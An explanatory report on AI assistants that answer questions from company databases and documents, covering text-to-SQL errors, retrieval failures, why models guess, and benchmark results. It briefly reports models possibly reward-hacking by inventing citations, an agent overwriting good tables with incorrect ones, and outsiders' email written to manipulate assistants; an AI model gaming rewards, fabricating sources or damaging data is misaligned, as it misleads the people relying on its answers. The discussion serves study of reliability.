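# Generative AI on Company Data: Reliability, Explanation, Data Leakage and Assurance

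## How companies use generative AI on their own data

Generative AI on company data is software that answers employees' plain-language questions from the company's own databases, documents, email and chat. Its central component is a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on a very large body of text and that produces new text or code one piece at a time. Below, "the model" always means an LLM. Training gives a model general knowledge and a command of English and programming languages, but no information about last week's orders or the terms of the Leeds office lease. Other software has to fetch that material and supply it to the model along with the question.

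The fetching method depends on what the employee is asking about. Some questions require a number from the data warehouse, the central database where a company collects its business records for analysis. Others concern documents and messages, such as contracts, meeting notes and email threads.

### Asking the data warehouse

A data warehouse stores data in tables, and analysts query them with SQL, a language for specifying which rows to select and what to calculate from them. Most employees cannot write SQL. Text-to-SQL software translates questions in ordinary language into SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, bases the commercial case for this software on the finding that about two in three workers worldwide have access to business intelligence tools, but only 21% feel confident working with data.

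Their worked example is about as small as an example can be. A table, Orders, has five columns: an order number, a customer number, a date, a year and an amount. An employee asks how many orders customers placed in 2023. The right SQL is:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`

"How many" has turned into an instruction to count rows, and "in 2023" into a filter on the year column.

Before the model writes that line, ordinary software puts together a text for it to work from. The core of this text is the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns but doesn't explain their business meaning. For example, the schema shows that the Orders table has a column for amounts, but not whether the amounts include tax. Commercial products add more. Genie, the question-answering tool that Databricks sells for its data warehouse, adds descriptions of tables and columns, notes from whoever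 set the tool up, sample values from some columns, example queries and the earlier chat, and filters all this for relevance to the question. The model therefore receives a description of the data and a few samples, while the rows of the Orders table, which may number in the millions, stay in the database.

The model then writes the query. Dave and colleagues state the task formally. With q for the question, S for the schema and Q for a possible query, the system's output is

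$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

which means: of all possible queries, the one with the highest probability, under the model, given the question and the schema. They count that query as correct only if its result matches what the user meant. The formula contains the user's words and not the user's meaning, so a probable query can still be a wrong one.

Conventional software then runs the query. According to Microsoft's documentation for the version of Genie on its own cloud, generated queries are always read-only, so a bad one can return a wrong figure but cannot alter the records. The database does the counting, so the arithmetic is as dependable as in any other report. The database also applies the user's permissions. A common kind is row-level security, which limits the rows of a table that a given user may see. Databricks' *Can AI summarize key trends in my data* states that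 the same row and column rules apply to questions asked through Genie, and Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent* adds that the permissions used are those of the person asking. The sales manager for Spain and the chief financial officer can therefore ask the same question, trigger the same SQL and get different totals.

The employee sees a table of results, sometimes with a chart, and an editable list of the active filters. Databricks' Genie also outlines the steps that led to the query and shows the SQL when the employee clicks "Show code".

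A single pass like this works for a five-column table, but real data warehouses are far larger and messier. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's warehouse has 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. One user complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, such as whether they include logged-out users. For warehouses like this, companies build agents, which are models that work in several steps, using tools such as search or database queries and reading the results. OpenAI's agent looks up the likely tables, writes and runs a query, and inspects the results. If a faulty filter has returned zero rows, the agent changes the query and tries again.

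*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a similar system. The model first picks tables from a compact summary of the schema. Software then expands only those tables into full descriptions, which the model uses to write the SQL. Further stages validate the query, run it and summarise the result, and a separate stage handles errors. The system passes the question, the chosen tables, the SQL, past errors and a retry count from stage to stage, so a retry can use the errors from earlier attempts.

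How well these systems work depends heavily on the text the model receives. Xu and colleagues give their agent past queries, descriptions by in-house experts, internal documents, corrections saved from earlier conversations, and notes that another AI tool derives from the code behind each table. In one example, a question about daily users of an image tool, the agent finished in 1 minute 22 seconds with the saved corrections but was still working after 22 minutes without them.

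### Asking about documents, email and chat

Suppose an employee asks how much notice the company must give to end its lease in Leeds. The answer is in a signed contract rather than a table, and a later email may have changed the contract.

Assistants handle such questions with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document store and gives them to the model with the question. Usually the software cuts the documents into passages beforehand and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages of similar meaning. It then converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest. OpenAI's data agent uses this method to search the company's Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages, and the retrieval software checks which of them the user may read when the question is asked.

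Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. According to Microsoft, when an employee types a question, Copilot first searches the company's mail, files and chats through a service called Microsoft Graph. It can use only what the signed-in employee already has permission to open. Copilot then adds the material it finds to the question and sends both to the model. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* calls this grounding, and lists meetings, customer accounts, attachments and the public web among the possible sources.

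At this point the model has only the question and a few passages from the archive, perhaps the termination clause and two emails that mention Leeds. If the search missed the email that changed the notice period, nothing in the model's input shows that this email exists.

In the warehouse case, the model writes an instruction and a database computes the answer, but here the model writes the answer itself. Grounding gives the model text to copy from but does not force it to copy, so the words "six months" on the employee's screen may come from the lease or from what the model learned about leases in general. A hallucination is an answer stated as fact that the data or sources do not support.

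After the model replies, Copilot may search again, and it runs security, compliance and privacy checks on the reply before displaying it. The employee then reads a paragraph, usually with links to the files or messages it is based on. The employee has to judge whether the paragraph is right, since the last step in Microsoft's account is that the user "can review and assess the response".

The two kinds of system increasingly overlap. For example, someone at OpenAI asked the data agent why use of one product feature had dipped in December. A query could show the dip, but the explanation was a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025 and caused the company to undercount use of the feature. Actual use may not have fallen at all. Answering such a question requires both the usage data and some record of what was happening at the time.

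### The difference from a dashboard

Long before language models, companies got figures from data warehouses, mostly through dashboards, which are pages of ready-made charts and totals. An analyst writes the query behind each chart in advance, deciding whether a cancelled order counts as an order, which of several dates determines the month, and which customers to leave out. Everyone who opens the chart then runs the same query and, on the same data, gets the same number. If the analyst decides badly, everyone sees the same wrong number, and correcting the query once fixes it for everyone.

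With text-to-SQL, those decisions are made when a user asks a question, and the model makes many of them. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks about business growth without naming a period. Their agent first asks which period the user means. If the user doesn't reply, it may assume the last seven days or the last 30. For a shop whose sales jumped last week after a flat month, the first choice shows rapid growth and the second shows little, although both queries are valid SQL and return accurate totals. The agent lists its assumptions beside each answer, so users who read them can tell which period it used.

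In exchange, the company gets answers to questions that no analyst prepared for, and gets them in minutes instead of days. OpenAI's staff ran the same analyses repeatedly, so the team now lets them save a recurring one, such as the weekly business report, as a fixed set of instructions. This restores some of the dashboard's consistency for the most common questions.

### How widely companies use it

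In the latest figures from the Census Bureau's business survey, 25.0% of American establishments used AI in some form, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The share using AI has risen since the period from December 2025 to early May 2026, when it was between 17% and 20% (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

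These surveys count every use of AI, including many that don't involve company records. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), also for Gallup, comes closest to measuring the uses described here. It reports that 49% of workers who use AI use it for search or research, and 18% use it for data science or analytics. The 49% must include many searches of the public web.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 80% of respondents to McKinsey's yearly survey said AI had made them personally more productive, while 37% credited it with at least some effect on their organisation's operating profit. The share crediting AI with an effect on profit was about the same as a year earlier.

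### Three concerns and four views

Companies that connect a model to their records worry first about wrong answers. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* describes the SQL that leading models write as "often syntactically correct but semantically wrong". The query runs and returns a number, but it answers a slightly different question from the one the employee asked.

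Companies also worry about leaks. An assistant that searches everything an employee has permission to open will find a salary file that someone shared with the whole company by mistake. The assistant also reads email from outsiders, who may have written it to manipulate the assistant.

The person who gets an answer often cannot check it. Xu and colleagues, who are engineers, print part of a query that runs to more than 180 lines and remark that it is hard to tell whether it joins the right tables. Checking is harder still for employees who use text-to-SQL because they do not know SQL, since they cannot read the query that produced the answer.

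People who build, buy and audit these systems disagree about what a company should rely on. Some favor stronger models. Xu and colleagues partly take this view, having found that their agent did worse with rigid instructions and better when the model decided how to proceed. Others would have the company define its business terms in advance and use software to enforce the definitions. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes such a design, with a curated set of definitions between the model and the database. Those most concerned about leaks would limit what the system can read, since it cannot disclose a file it never receives. Still others would rely mainly on human review of important answers and on formal assurance, meaning testing, documentation, review and audit that give grounds for trusting a system.

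## How a plausible answer comes to be wrong

If neither the user's question nor the description of the tables includes the company's rule for what counts as revenue, the model has to use its own. The result can be far off, as an example with just four rows of data can show.

### A valid query with a wrong total

A garage keeps its sales in a table called `order_lines`. Each row is one line of an order, such as a part or an hour of labour.

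| order_id | type | status | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | retail | closed | 100 |
| 1 | retail | closed | 200 |
| 2 | warranty | closed | 150 |
| 3 | retail | open | 50 |

The company counts only closed retail orders as service revenue. A manager asks for the service revenue and the average value of an order. This query gives the right answer:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount),
       COUNT(DISTINCT order_id),
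       SUM(amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT order_id)
FROM order_lines
WHERE type = 'retail' AND status = 'closed';
```

The last line keeps only the two rows of order 1. They add up to 300 and belong to one order, so the average order is worth 300.

A model that has seen only the column names might write something simpler:

`SELECT SUM(amount), COUNT(*), AVG(amount) FROM order_lines;`

This query adds up all four rows and returns 500. `COUNT(*)` counts rows, so the manager reads that there were four orders, although the table holds three and only one qualifies. The average comes out at 125.

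The query lacks the filters for closed and retail orders. It also mistakes the table's grain, or what one row stands for. Each row is one line of an order, but the query counts it as a whole order. As a result, revenue is two-thirds too high and the average is less than half its true value. Fixing only one of these faults gives another believable but wrong average. It is 150 if the query has the filters but still counts lines as orders, and about 167 if it counts orders correctly but lacks the filters.

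All these queries run without error. The database checks that the SQL is grammatical and that the columns exist, but it has no record of the rule about closed retail orders, so it cannot check the 500 against that rule. An agent that retries after an empty result would not retry here, because 500 looks like an ordinary answer. More generally, Dave and colleagues write that the range of valid SQL is enormous and only a tiny fraction of it has the right meaning for any given question.

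### The kinds of error

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) sorts the errors of such systems into eight kinds, to test software that checks queries before they run. Pillai works at Cox Automotive, and the examples come from car dealers, whose workshops record each job as a "repair order". The last column, on what the user would notice, is this report's addition.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Sign of trouble |
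|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The query names a table or column that does not exist | It reads `net_revenue` from a table the database lacks | Error message |
| Metric | The model invents or changes a business formula | It calculates "customer lifetime value", which the company never defined | None |
| Join | The query links tables by a route the company has not approved | It matches vehicles directly to lines of repair orders | Usually none |
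| Grain | The query counts or adds at the wrong level | It counts repair-order lines as repair orders | None |
| Filter | The query leaves out a required condition | It includes warranty work in revenue from paying customers | None |
| Security | The query ignores limits on what the user may see | It shows a regional manager every dealer in the country | None |
| Explanation | The answer gives a cause that the data do not support | It blames a fall in revenue on staffing, without evidence | None |
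| Cost | The query reads far more data than it needs | It scans every large table with no date limit | Slow answer or higher bill |

Joins, which match rows of one table with rows of another, often cause grain errors. Suppose the garage charged 10 for delivery on order 1 and keeps that charge in a separate table with one row per order. Joining that table to the order lines copies the 10 onto both lines of order 1, so a query that adds up delivery charges for that order returns 20 instead of 10.

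The security error can arise in Pillai's design because the query must contain the access restriction as a condition, and a model can leave it out just as it can leave out "closed orders only". The regional manager then gets an accurate national total, which answers the wrong question and reveals data the manager is not allowed to see. The error does not arise where the database itself applies the access rules, as with Databricks.

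Most of the table describes silent errors, which are wrong answers with no error message or other sign that they are wrong. Pillai considers them worse than a failed query because the answer looks authoritative. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) make the same point in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* and add that the user, who cannot see the SQL, trusts the output and uses it to make a business decision.

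Shen and colleagues, cited by Rumiantsau and Fokeev, provide some evidence on how common each kind of error is. They analysed 4,602 incorrect queries from four systems on two public tests. Schema errors caused more than 80% of the failures to execute, which a system can notice and retry. On one of the tests, BIRD, 36.1% of all errors came from misreading the question or the schema, and such queries will often run. Public tests give the model a fairly complete question, so this count probably understates errors over company terms.

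Company terms are hard to interpret because somebody at the company decided what they mean. Rumiantsau and Fokeev give three examples for a retailer: "revenue" covers online sales without cancelled orders, "region" is where the customer lives, not where the shop is, and "inventory" is the latest daily count. A model that adds up daily counts would report 3,000 units for a shop that held the same 100 units for 30 days. Both work at Cube, which sells software for recording these definitions, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, but the inventory figure would be wrong regardless.

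### When the answer comes from documents

Questions about documents go wrong in other ways. Suppose the Leeds lease requires six months' notice, but a later email, which both sides accepted, raised this to nine.

If the search misses the email, the model reports six months, with a link to a genuine contract.

The search may also return an old version. An early draft of the lease that said three months is probably still in the archive, and its termination clause differs from the signed one by a single word. The two clauses have nearly identical embeddings, so a similarity search can rank the draft first unless the software also checks dates or signatures.

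An assistant that finds both the lease and the email can still answer wrongly, because the two documents give different periods. A careful assistant would report both periods and say that the email is later. One that picks the lease because it looks more official gives the wrong number, even though it cites a good source.

Finally, the answer can go beyond what the passage supports. If the clause allows the company to leave on six months' notice after the fifth year, a summary that mentions only the six months' notice omits a condition. A reader who opens the link will see the words "six months" and may read no further.

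Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured some of these failures in three commercial products, from OpenAI, Google and their own employer, CustomGPT.ai. They loaded 1,000 documents into each product and asked it 1,000 factual questions, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 28.6% of the questions correctly without the documents and 94.8% when it could retrieve them.

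For 18 of the questions, the document that was supposed to hold the answer turned out not to. The right response to these is abstention, which means declining to answer or asking for clarification instead of guessing. In 54 attempts each, CustomGPT.ai's product answered 9 times, OpenAI's 12 times and Google's 53 times. The gap between Google's product and the other two is far too large to be chance, even with so few questions. Favourable instructions for the authors' own product, CustomGPT.ai's, don't explain the gap either, because only the OpenAI and Google products were instructed to decline when the documents held no answer.

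Of the 53 answers from Google's product, 33 were correct, because the model had learned the facts in training. That training would not help with the Leeds lease. Although they tested only public facts, Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same habit to produce fabrications on private documents.

Outside those 18 questions, each product gave wrong answers about 2% of the time. CustomGPT.ai cited sources for 98% of its wrong answers, and Google's product had retrieved passages for all of its own. (OpenAI's product doesn't provide the equivalent data.) A link under an answer therefore shows that the search returned something, but very little about whether it settles the question. Retrieval also wasn't the cause of every failure. In pilot runs, the model had received passages containing the right answer in a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures.

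### Why models guess

The best-known explanation of why models answer without grounds is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. The explanation has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Kalai and colleagues show that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that produces text can also serve as a judge: label a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the judging is bound to go wrong, so is the writing, and leaving out some small terms the relation is

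$$\text{rate of wrong statements} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of wrong judgements}$$

A model makes few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Last week's orders and the Leeds lease are a more extreme case because they don't appear in the training text at all.

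During post-training, the later stages of training, developers correct many such errors and use tests to judge their progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday at random. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors.

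OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

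The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstaining 0, and a wrong answer cost c points. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if the expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

To make the break-even point equal some chosen confidence t, set

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

because then c/(1 + c) = t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer. At 90% it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so answering and abstaining are equally good. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and it should abstain.

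With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the newer OpenAI model would score 22 − 9 × 26 = −212 points per hundred questions and the older one −651. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score zero and beat both. The comparison is a little unfair because the test's questions mentioned no penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in each question of the main tests that developers already compete on. They think a separate hallucination test would be outweighed by all the others.

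A company can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how confident its assistant should be before answering. If a wrong revenue figure does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should not answer when its confidence is below 90%.

Connecting the model to company documents does not remove the incentive to guess. When the search finds nothing useful, a test that scores a wrong answer the same as no answer still rewards guessing.

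### Tests of the guessing account

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, the same researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost one point. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who measured only accuracy would reject the safeguard.

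When the questions stated a penalty, the models abstained more as it rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The threshold rule works only if a model's confidence is roughly accurate, and these models were overconfident.

Newer models do better, at least when the penalty for a wrong answer is low. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a factual test on which a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones and declining to answer is not penalized. GPT-6 Astra leads with 44 out of a possible 100, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 43. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%, so the results do not show how these models would do if the threshold were 90%.

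Overconfidence also appears when the model has documents to read. *CalibraRL* (2026) found an average gap of about 32 percentage points between confidence and correctness in retrieval-based answering. More confident answers were right more often, but many wrong answers still had confidence scores above 0.8, so a company that released every answer above that threshold would release many wrong ones.

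It is harder to establish whether the scoring causes the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to openly available models, in versions from before and after post-training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. In post-trained models, asking for citations raised the rate far more than asking for a longer answer did. These results fit the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also predicted that invention would rise most where the incentive to invent was strongest, and it did not. Post-training also teaches models to follow users' requests, and a model that always supplies the citations it is asked for would produce much the same figures. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

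*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of roughly that type, using mathematics problems instead of citations. The models received a reward during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. So rewards can change how often a model guesses. The experiment does not show how much of the guessing in today's products comes from the rewards their developers used.

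Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the account altogether. They argue that a language model only continues text plausibly and has no internal way to detect that it lacks a fact, so new scoring can change the style of its answers but not the cause of its errors. They favour an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks whatever it cannot confirm.

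Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is too strong as it stands. "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, and the models in the *Nature* experiment produced it more often as the stakes rose. They would reply that this is just another learned pattern. That may be true, but a user needs a pattern that tracks the chance of being wrong. The two sides disagree less about the remedy than they seem to. To show that hallucination is avoidable, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know", which is much like the outside checker.

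Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit for company data. Their analysis leaves out errors that depend on something missing from the question, such as when a user asks about "phones" but means landlines. The garage manager's question about service revenue also leaves something out. A model could be 95% sure that adding up the amount column gives service revenue, and for most companies' tables it might be right. It would clear the 90% threshold and report 500.

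## The case for relying on stronger models

The garage's model returned 500 because it was given only four column names and wrote a single query. People who would rely on stronger models blame a lack of skill and a lack of context, and they expect both shortcomings to fade. A careful analyst would have noticed that counting lines is not the same as counting orders, and better models make fewer mistakes of this kind. The model also had no chance to look for the rule about closed retail orders, but a model that works as an agent can find such context itself. If this view is right, a company that builds elaborate systems around the weaknesses of today's models will soon be maintaining systems it doesn't need.

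Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues this case in *Agent Harness Design* (2026). A "harness" is the software around a model that runs its loop and supplies its tools. Engineers build it on assumptions about what the model can't do, and these "grow stale as Claude gets more capable". For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so the engineers added resets that cleared the text. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and the resets became "dead weight". On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, three models could summarise their own earlier work to save space. With the same setup, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 68% and Opus 4.6 84%.

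*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) applies the argument to company data. Anthropic's data team often sees companies build "a significant amount of infrastructure" around weaknesses that disappear with the next models. The team writes that waiting for those models is cheaper but may not suit a company that needs correct answers now.

Anthropic sells models, so it gains if companies accept this. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has less at stake, and it reports that its internal data agent became more accurate after engineers removed almost all of its tools. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), the first version had 18 specialised tools and succeeded 80% of the time. The new version, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and a single tool for running ordinary file commands, succeeded 100% of the time and ran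 3.5 times faster. A perfect score suggests that the test was short or easy. Vercel also kept its semantic layer, a written set of the company's approved metrics and joins, and these are the files that the agent browses.

### How a data agent works

Suppose the garage manager puts the same question, about service revenue and the average order, to an agent. A typical agent works like this:

1. It searches the data catalogue, an index of the company's tables and documents, for "service revenue". It finds `order_lines` and perhaps a memo from the finance department.
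2. It reads the table's description and samples some values. The `type` column contains "retail" and "warranty", `status` contains "open" and "closed", and order 1 appears twice.
3. It writes a query.
4. The database runs the query and returns a result or an error.
5. The agent reads what came back. An error about a missing column is easy to fix. A total of 500 looks normal, but the agent has now seen warranty work and open orders in the table, so it has some reason to check whether they count.
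6. It revises the query, or searches for more information, and tries again.
7. Some agents write several queries separately and compare the results.

Agents differ in the steps they take before giving an answer. The agent in *APEX-SQL* (2026) explores the data before it writes anything. The agent in *ProSPy* (2026) fetches data with SQL, finishes the calculation in Python, and revises the code after an error or an invalid result. The agent in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* can run up to 20 trial queries per question, each with a five-row preview, before the final one.

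Comparing several queries usually means taking a majority vote on their results, as APEX-SQL does and as *FlexSQL* (2026) does with eight attempts. If three attempts each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$$

Voting therefore removes some accidental slips, but not errors that all the attempts share. If the agent never finds the rule about closed retail orders, it may write eight queries that all return 500. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a public test, APEX-SQL produced at least one correct query in eight for 68.44% of the questions. For the other 31.56%, no method of choosing among the eight could have given the right answer.

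### The record on Spider 2.0-Snow

Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions about large databases that run on Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse. According to the test's home page, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, these databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a correct answer can take more than 100 lines of SQL. An answer counts as correct if its result matches that of a reference query.

Spider-Agent, a simple agent supplied by the lab, answered 129 of the 547 questions correctly (23.58%) with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The top score in a copy of the leaderboard stored at the end of May 2026 was 90.31%. That copy was probably already out of date, because the start-up Genloop (2026) had announced a score of 96.7%, or 529 questions, on 31 March. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) cites this as still the top score on the leaderboard on 24 September.

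Scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) recounts that the maintainers have kept revising the scoring because many questions have several valid answers. Auditors have also found that many of the reference queries are wrong. Still, no plausible correction would fully explain the difference between 24% and 97%.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from stronger models. Some entries on the stored leaderboard share an agent or a model, which allows a rough comparison:

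| Agent | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spider-Agent | GPT-4o | 12.98 |
| Spider-Agent | o1-preview | 23.58 |
| Spider-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78 |
| ReFoRCE | o1-preview | 31.26 |
| ReFoRCE | o3 | 62.89 |
| Spider-Agent | DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55 |
| DSR-SQL | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.80 |

The ReFoRCE agent's score doubled with a newer OpenAI model, although its developers may have changed the agent as well. DeepSeek-R1's score rose sixfold with a different agent. So the leaderboard contains evidence both for crediting the model and for crediting the software around it.

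The same goes for systems near the top. The semantic-layer agent scored 94.15% with Gemini 3 Pro, and its accuracy fell substantially when its developers turned off the model's extended reasoning. But the agent also relied on hand-written descriptions of every database, so the developers attribute the score to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

A related test, Spider 2.0-DBT, has 68 tasks in which an agent must repair a broken data project. JetBrains, which led the test in February, reports in *#1 on Spider 2.0–DBT Benchmark* (2026) that its biggest gains came from better context and a strict order of work. Re-running the agent and picking the best output often made it less reliable. JetBrains also removed the agent's unrestricted access to the command line, which is nearly the opposite of what Vercel did, probably because the two agents do different jobs. Vercel's agent can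 only read the warehouse, whereas the JetBrains agent edits files and builds tables, and it had been overwriting good tables with incorrect ones.

The stored leaderboard has no entry for plain Spider-Agent with a model from 2026. An experiment can measure what stronger models contribute only if it gives several models the same questions and tools.

### The same questions for three models

In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment at Google. Their software simulates companies, including a bank, an insurer and a chain of coffee shops, and events such as a new revenue policy or a change to a table. Each event leaves traces in the company's tables, memos and catalogue. The software also records every change in a log that the tested models never see. The researchers can check the reference answers against this log. They generated 256 tasks and seven companies, one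 of which has about 1,400 tables. About 80% of the tasks need evidence from documents or the catalogue as well as a query.

Three models attempted each task three times at each of four levels of access. Gemma 4 26B is a small model that anyone can download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a much larger one, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a leading commercial model. At the first level, the model received only the schema and had one attempt, with a retry if the query failed to run. At the second, it also received the one document that best matched the question in a keyword search. At the third, it worked as an agent with tools for searching tables, documents and a glossary of business terms. At the fourth, it could explore the same material as files from a command line.

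| Access to data | Gemma 4 26B (%) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 33.3 | 41.9 | 54.6 |
| Schema and one document | 42.3 | 56.2 | 71.2 |
| Agent with search tools | 54.6 | 76.6 | 86.6 |
| Agent with files and command line | 47.1 | 77.7 | 88.8 |

One retrieved document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points. Searching in several steps added another 12 to 20.

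Opus led at every level. Its lead over Gemma grew from 21 points with the schema alone to 32 with search tools and 42 with files. Its lead over DeepSeek did not widen, although Zhang and colleagues write that it grew over both downloadable models. DeepSeek trailed by 13 points with the schema alone and by 10 or 11 as an agent. A model apparently needs a certain level of ability to benefit from searching a large archive. In the company with 1,400 tables, search tools raised Gemma's score only from 22% to 35%, but raised DeepSeek's from 31% to 71% and Opus's from 54% to 89%.

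Stronger models also searched more efficiently. Opus made about 10 tool calls per task with the search tools, compared with 26.5 for DeepSeek, and read less than a third as much text per correct answer.

The glossary test most directly supports the claim that scaffolding quickly becomes outdated. When the researchers removed the glossary from the agents that worked with files, overall accuracy changed by less than 3 points, because Opus and DeepSeek recovered the same definitions from the original documents. A company that paid someone to compile that glossary would have gained little accuracy.

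However, access mattered about as much as strength. Gemma with search tools scored 54.6%, exactly what Opus scored with only the schema.

Some of Opus's remaining failures are harmless. In 56% of its failed runs with files, it calculated the right numbers but laid them out differently from the reference answer. Counting those runs as correct would raise its score to 94%. Other failures are silent errors. For example, one task asked for the number of Bronze loyalty members as of 21 August, but a later event had overwritten members' tiers. Opus used the current tiers in all 12 runs and reported 880 members instead of 826. In two of those runs, the table with the historical tiers appeared in its search results, but Opus never queried it.

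### Rules that nobody wrote down

The main objection to relying on stronger models is that analysts know some rules that are not written down, and no model, however intelligent, can infer them from a list of columns. For example, revenue at SynthCorp's music store excludes purchases that test accounts make every night, among other exceptions. With only the schema, Opus answered 15.5% of the store's questions correctly.

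Those who favour stronger models reply that a company's rules nearly always leave traces, which an agent can find in old queries, dashboards and documents. When Opus could read the music store's files, it got 94% right.

But few companies write documents as helpful as SynthCorp's. Zhang and colleagues report that 91% of the required facts name the exact table, column or code, and 93% of the documents contain pieces of SQL. An agent that finds the right document therefore has little left to work out.

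Anthropic's data team tested the reply on a real data warehouse by giving its agent search access to thousands of files of past SQL from dashboards and analysts' notebooks. The team confirmed that the agent read the files before every answer, but accuracy changed by less than one point, even though the files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions it got wrong. Written instructions helped much more, raising Claude's score on the team's test questions from at most 21% to consistently above 95%.

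A defender could fairly say that the agent had the information but failed to use it, and that better models overcome this kind of failure. That may be right for many questions. But an old query is weaker evidence than a memo. It shows that an analyst once counted only closed retail orders, and the next file may contain a query that counts everything, because another analyst wanted to know how busy the workshop was. Both queries are correct for their purpose. A stronger model may guess better which one the manager has in mind, but it can't find the agreed meaning of "service revenue" if nobody has settled it.

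The agent can also ask someone for missing information, as OpenAI's does, and save what it learns. In one case described by Xu and colleagues, that agent lacked the rule that an experiment's data had to be filtered by one specific string, and a saved note fixed the problem for later questions. One correction can therefore record a rule that nobody had written down. This works if the agent detects that something is missing and the person it asks knows the rule, which the garage manager might not. If the agent doesn't ask, somebody has to notice that 500 is wrong before anyone can correct it.

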